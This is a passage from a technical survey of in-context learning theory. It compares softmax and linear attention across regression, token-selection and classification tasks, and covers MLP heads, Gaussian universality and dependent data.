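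Where the equivalence holds, softmax attention has the same failures as linear attention. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (Barnfield, Sen and Sur, 2026) studies prompts in which each input is a hidden number times a vector $m$, plus noise, and its label is the same hidden number times $\zeta$. Both $m$ and $\zeta$ are new in every prompt. The average of $y_ix_i$ tends to $\zeta m$, but the best weight vector is $\zeta m/(1+\|m\|^2)$. A layer would have to multiply the average by 1/2 when $\|m\|^2=1$ and by 1/5 when $\|m\|^2=4$, which no fixed weights can do.

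They proved that if $\|m\|$ and $\zeta$ vary continuously, no fixed weights make a single layer converge to the best prediction, whether its attention is linear or softmax with any finite number of heads. If all prompts shared the same covariance spectrum, one layer would be enough. A stack of linearised cross-attention layers, trained by gradient flow, does reach the optimum as the number of layers and the prompt length grow. The examples within each prompt are independent and Gaussian.

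### Long but finite prompts

Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, bounded the difference between a prompt of $L$ tokens and an infinite one. For fixed weights, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln L}{L^{c/\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the tokens and $c$ depends on the weights and the dimension. They proved a similar bound for the gradients. Both bounds require independent tokens whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. The tokens do not have to be Gaussian, but without that assumption the infinite-prompt limit is generally not linear.

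The rate may be much slower than the usual $1/L$ because large queries make the exponential weights very uneven, so that a few examples dominate the average. Scaling down the scores and scaling up the output avoids this, but it also magnifies the random error in the plain average of the labels. For isotropic inputs and a query of typical length, a short calculation gives the sampling variance of softmax attention relative to linear attention in long prompts. If the scores have variance $\tau^2$, the ratio is

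$$\frac{e^{\tau^2}(d/\tau^2+1)}{d+1}.$$

For 100-dimensional inputs, this gives:

| Variance of the scores | Sampling variance relative to linear attention |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

The scale therefore matters a great deal. For isotropic inputs, training in the infinite-prompt limit produces weights that give scores a variance of about $\sqrt d$, which is 10 in this example. Those weights would work poorly on most finite prompts, but training on finite prompts can produce weights that give flatter scores.

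Boursier and Boyer's main theorem shows that if gradient flow on infinite prompts stays in a bounded region, then gradient flow on long enough finite prompts ends with a loss at most slightly higher. Combined with the linear-attention proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, this shows that one softmax layer learns noiseless in-context regression to any desired accuracy, even when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The theorem does not give the required prompt length. An earlier proof by Siyu Chen and colleagues gives explicit rates, but only for isotropic inputs.

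In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, and the gap narrowed as prompts got longer. This may be because softmax attention needs more examples to reach the same sampling error, even at the best scale, as the table shows. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) transfers optimisation results from linear to softmax attention in the same way, for a task in which attention reconstructs a token from the others.

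In all these results, the weights stay bounded while the prompt grows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) instead lets the sharpness $\beta$ of the attention increase with the prompt length $n$. Only tokens within a distance of order $\beta^{-1/2}$ of the query then get substantial weight. If $\beta$ grows slowly, the number of these tokens still goes to infinity, and attention averages over them. If $\beta$ grows fast enough, attention selects the nearest token, and the comparison with linear attention no longer applies. Precise induction heads also depend on sharp attention, so we can infer little about them from the equivalence.

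### When one token holds the answer

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that requires selecting one token instead of averaging over all of them. The label depends on only one of $L$ tokens, at a random position, through a fixed direction $v^*$. A second fixed direction, $k^*$, provides evidence about the position. In one version of the task, the relevant token has a higher average projection onto $k^*$ than the others.

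Let $\chi_\ell$ be the projection of token $\ell$ onto $k^*$, scaled to have variance one, and let the relevant token's projection have mean $\sqrt\nu$ instead of zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token $\ell$ is the relevant one is proportional to $e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_\ell}$. The best prediction is the sum of the tokens' projections onto $v^*$, weighted by these probabilities. A softmax layer with the right key and value vectors computes this sum exactly, so softmax attention reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest possible expected error.

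Linear attention cannot do this, since its output is a polynomial in the tokens. With ten tokens and $\nu=100$, its error is 0.09, where always predicting zero gives 1. Its error shrinks only like $1/\nu$ as the signal gets stronger, whereas that of softmax attention shrinks exponentially. In another version, the relevant token is always the one with the largest projection onto $k^*$. Softmax attention can then make its error as small as desired by increasing the scores. From the formula that Duranthon and colleagues derived, the errors of linear attention are:

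| Number of tokens | Error of linear attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

These values assume that the key vector has no component along $v^*$ and the value vector none along $k^*$. Duranthon and colleagues support this restriction with stability arguments and simulations, but do not prove that training always satisfies it.

The normalising sum helps even when there is no evidence about the position. If a sequence is equally likely to have one, two or three tokens, the best linear attention layer has an error of 0.50 and the best softmax layer has an error of 0.39. The softmax layer does better because it divides by the actual number of tokens. Applying a bounded nonlinear function to each score separately also worked poorly when lengths varied. Replacing the exponential with softplus, which grows only linearly for large scores, kept the benefit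 of normalisation but did worse as sequences got longer.

Softmax attention also had the lower error when trained on limited data, although it no longer matched the best possible method. The exact curves for this case come from the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. In the first version of the task, the tokens are independent given the position of the relevant token, which is the only one with a shifted mean. In the second, all tokens are independent Gaussian draws. The two directions are the same in every prompt, so the model has to infer a position from each prompt but not a new regression rule.

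This advantage is consistent with the large-prompt equivalence. With fixed weights, a single token's influence disappears as the prompt grows, so softmax attention has to become sharper in longer prompts to keep selecting that token.

### Classification as a weighted vote

In classification, softmax attention has an advantage even when many examples are relevant. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) gave one-layer models 100 points on a sphere, divided among five classes, and asked them to classify a new point. Every prompt had new classes, each consisting of the points closest to one hidden centre.

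A linear attention layer can take one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, starting from zero. Softmax attention replaces the dot product between two points with a measure of closeness. For vectors of length one,

$$e^{x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2}=e^{1/\sigma^2}\,e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

so the exponential score is a constant times a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$. The layer takes one gradient step in the feature space of this kernel, with a step size inversely proportional to the total kernel weight around the query. Because the step starts from zero, this amounts to a vote in which nearby examples count more.

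The variable step size makes the model more confident when a query's close neighbours agree, regardless of how many there are. For example, one query might have ten equally close neighbours, eight from class A and two from class B, while another has a single close neighbour, from class A. With a fixed step size, A's lead is six times as large for the first query as for the second. After normalisation, the lead is 0.6 for the first query and 1 for the second.

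Dragutinović and colleagues separated the effects of kernel width and variable step size. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width but a fixed step size was about as accurate as the trained softmax layer, but had a higher loss because its confidence was less appropriate. A softmax layer with a badly chosen, fixed width gained little from the variable step size. Most trained softmax layers closely matched the proposed algorithm, but some learned the opposite strategy of ruling out the classes of the most distant points.

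The algebra requires vectors of equal length, but the examples need not be independent or Gaussian. The experiments use independently drawn points, with the same number from each class. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that training finds them is experimental. *In-context classification* (2026) studies calibration and noise in a simpler design with linear attention, using softmax only to turn the output into probabilities.

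### A linear block for tasks with a shared mean

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, analysed a minimal MLP block, a linear map with no activation function. The task vectors in their regression problem have a common mean $\beta^*$ that is not zero, so pretraining can provide useful information about every new task. The best model of this kind predicts

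$$\hat y=\Big(\beta^*-\Gamma\,\frac1n\sum_i(x_i\cdot\beta^*-y_i)\,x_i\Big)\cdot x.$$

This is one gradient step that starts from $\beta^*$ instead of zero. The attention layer computes the correction from the part of each label that $\beta^*$ does not explain, and the linear map computes $\beta^*\cdot x$ from the query and adds it. Attention alone cannot add this term exactly, because its entire contribution to the query's label slot comes from averages over the prompt.

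For example, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional with variance one, the labels have no noise, and the tasks have mean 10 and variance one. With 40 examples, the best attention-only layer has an expected squared error of $101\times2/42\approx4.8$, because it has to estimate the whole task vector from the prompt. The block has to estimate only the deviation from the mean, so its error is $2/42\approx0.05$. In general, the extra error of the attention-only layer is at least $2/(3(n+1))$ times the average square of $\beta^*\cdot x$. This extra error approaches zero as the prompt gets longer, but for any fixed prompt length it grows without bound as the shared mean gets larger.

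Six-layer GPT-2 models showed a similar difference. With 20-dimensional inputs, changing every entry of the task mean from 0 to 10 raised the loss from 0.003 to 0.013 with MLP blocks and from 0.024 to 8.871 without them. The average squared label is 101 times larger when the entries are 10, which explains part of the increase, but the loss without MLP blocks rose about 370-fold.

The theorems assume independent Gaussian inputs. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also proved that gradient flow finds the optimum when applied directly to $\beta$ and $\Gamma$, but they left open whether it also does when applied to the block's actual weight matrices.

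### Nonlinear MLP heads

A linear block cannot represent a nonlinear rule such as $y=\phi(\xi\cdot x)$, where $\xi$ is the hidden task vector. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, therefore put a nonlinear MLP head after linear attention. Their features are the products of each entry of the query with each entry of the average of $y_ix_i$, and with the average of $y_i^2$. If $h$ is the vector of these $d(d+1)$ features, the model predicts

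$$\hat y=\frac1{\sqrt k}\,a^\top\sigma(Fh),$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units, $\sigma$ the activation function, and $F$ and $a$ the trainable weights. Training takes one gradient step on $F$, then fits $a$ by ridge regression on fresh prompts. The prompt length grows in proportion to $d$, and the numbers of prompts and hidden units grow in proportion to $d^2$.

Their theorem states that this model has the same limiting error as one with a simpler activation function,

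$$\hat\sigma(t)=\sum_{i=0}^p\frac{c_i}{i!}\,\mathrm{He}_i(t)+c_*\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise. The Hermite polynomials $\mathrm{He}_i$, which begin $1$, $t$ and $t^2-1$, are uncorrelated with one another when $t$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

At initialization, each hidden unit's input is a sum of about $d^2$ features with independent Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian for a given prompt. Its variance is nearly the same in every prompt because the length of $h$ is. Demir and Doğan then show that the hidden inputs and $\xi\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian in the limit, and that the gradient step mostly changes $F$ along a single direction. The high-degree Hermite terms carry almost no information about the label, so independent noise of the same variance can replace them. This kind of replacement is called Gaussian universality.

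A low-degree polynomial can capture most of the activation function. For ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, the mean square is 0.5 when $t$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The terms up to degree two account for all but 0.011 of it, and those up to degree four for all but 0.005. In simulations with $d=80$, the degree-four model's error closely matched the original model's.

The theorem requires independent Gaussian inputs within each prompt, although their covariance may differ between data sources. It also restricts the size of the gradient step and the covariance of the features. The main simulations use steps of order $d^2$, larger than the theorem allows, so the close agreement between their curves supports the equivalence but does not test the theorem. The curves also agree on English and German product reviews, whose text embeddings are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian.

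The architecture differs from an ordinary transformer block because $F$ combines the attention weights with the first layer of the MLP. Each hidden unit in effect has its own preconditioner, as if the model had $k$ separate attention heads. In an ordinary block, all the hidden units share the output of a few heads.

A larger gradient step lowered the error when one direction was much more common than the others among the task vectors, but not when all task directions were equally common, even if the inputs had a preferred direction.

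*Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models* (Demir and Doğan, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, leaves $F$ at its random initial values and trains only $a$. It finds the same kind of polynomial equivalence, again for independent Gaussian inputs. With ReLU labels, a ReLU head did better than linear attention once the number of examples per prompt roughly reached the input dimension. A tanh head gave little or no improvement. The error peaked when the number of hidden units was close to the number of pretraining prompts, unless the ridge penalty was large enough.

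Tanh is weak here because it is an odd function. If $\sigma$ is linear or tanh, reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of every feature and therefore of the prediction. But a ReLU label is $u/2+|u|/2$ with $u=\xi\cdot x$, and the second term does not change sign with the query. No linear or tanh head can learn that term, which accounts for half of the label's mean square. A ReLU head does not have this restriction.

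### Which steps survive dependence

Dependent examples affect the steps of these calculations differently. The table assumes a stationary process.

| Step | Correlated Gaussian inputs | Markov chain of discrete tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging a polynomial in the data | Wick's theorem still applies | Requires the chain's joint probabilities |
| Softmax output settles in long prompts | Yes, if correlations die out | Yes, if the chain mixes |
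| The limit is linear in the query | Yes | Generally no |
| Proof of the finite-prompt bound by Boursier and Boyer | Fails, because it uses independent tokens | Fails for the same reason |

For linear attention, correlation changes the exact average only slightly. If the inputs are correlated across positions and the query is independent of them, Wick's theorem gives

$$\mathbb E[S^2]=\Big(1+\frac{(d+1)\,\kappa}{n}\Big)I,$$

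where $\kappa$ is the quantity in the effective context length that Letey and colleagues derived.

The Gaussian limit of softmax attention also extends to some dependent data. In a stable linear dynamical system with Gaussian noise, neighbouring states are jointly Gaussian, and averages over a long trajectory converge to averages over the stationary distribution, so the shift-of-the-mean calculation applies unchanged. For the system $x_t=wx_{t-1}+\xi_t$, the output of a softmax layer with fixed weights therefore has the same long-run form as that of a linear layer, $V(\alpha_1w+\alpha_2)$ times the current state, where $V$ is the task-dependent variance of the states. The one-layer limitation that Cole and colleagues proved for linear attention should then hold for softmax attention too.

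For Markov chains of discrete tokens, linear and softmax attention still differ. In the prompt A B A A B A, an induction head with sharp softmax attention gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A, because it divides by the number of matches. With the same keys, linear attention divides by the prompt length, which gives 2/6 and 1/6. A fixed multiplier cannot correct the linear output, because the right multiplier depends on how common the current token is in the prompt.

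Selecting a single token also becomes harder when neighbours are correlated. Suppose that in the single-location task, the projections onto $k^*$ have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, and that this correlation halves with each further step. Away from the ends of the sequence, Bayes' rule then scores position $\ell$ by

$$\sqrt\nu\,\big(1.67\,\chi_\ell-0.67\,(\chi_{\ell-1}+\chi_{\ell+1})\big)$$

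instead of $\sqrt\nu\,\chi_\ell$. A high value is weaker evidence if the neighbouring values are also high. One softmax layer acting on separate tokens cannot compute this score, so an earlier layer would have to combine neighbours first.

For the nonlinear MLP heads, the random weights in $F$ make each hidden input Gaussian for a given prompt, whether or not the examples are independent. The argument also relies on the variance of this input being nearly the same in every prompt. This can fail in an autoregression, where the variance of the states depends on the task. Across prompts, the hidden inputs then follow a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and the Hermite polynomials are no longer uncorrelated. The theorem also describes only one gradient step on $F$, so it would not directly cover the MLP blocks that learn to store transition matrices in models trained on a limited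 list of chains.

The convergence proofs for Markov chains and causal trees handle softmax attention, and one includes a feed-forward layer, but they give bounds instead of exact error curves. Boursier and Boyer name in-context n-gram prediction as a possible next application of their method. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes MLP blocks, which determine the statistic that attention averages over the prompt. Its theory leaves out softmax and assumes that the order of the examples carries no information, which excludes Markov chains.

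*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) comes closer to sequence prediction. In one of its examples, a softmax layer with several heads predicts the last token of a sequence. That token is a sum of transformed earlier tokens, and random gates determine which ones contribute, with probabilities that depend on how the tokens interact. The squared error depends on the data only through products of pairs of tokens, so the example belongs to the paper's general class of models. However, only the last token depends on the others, so the example does not cover a process that generates every token from the ones before it.
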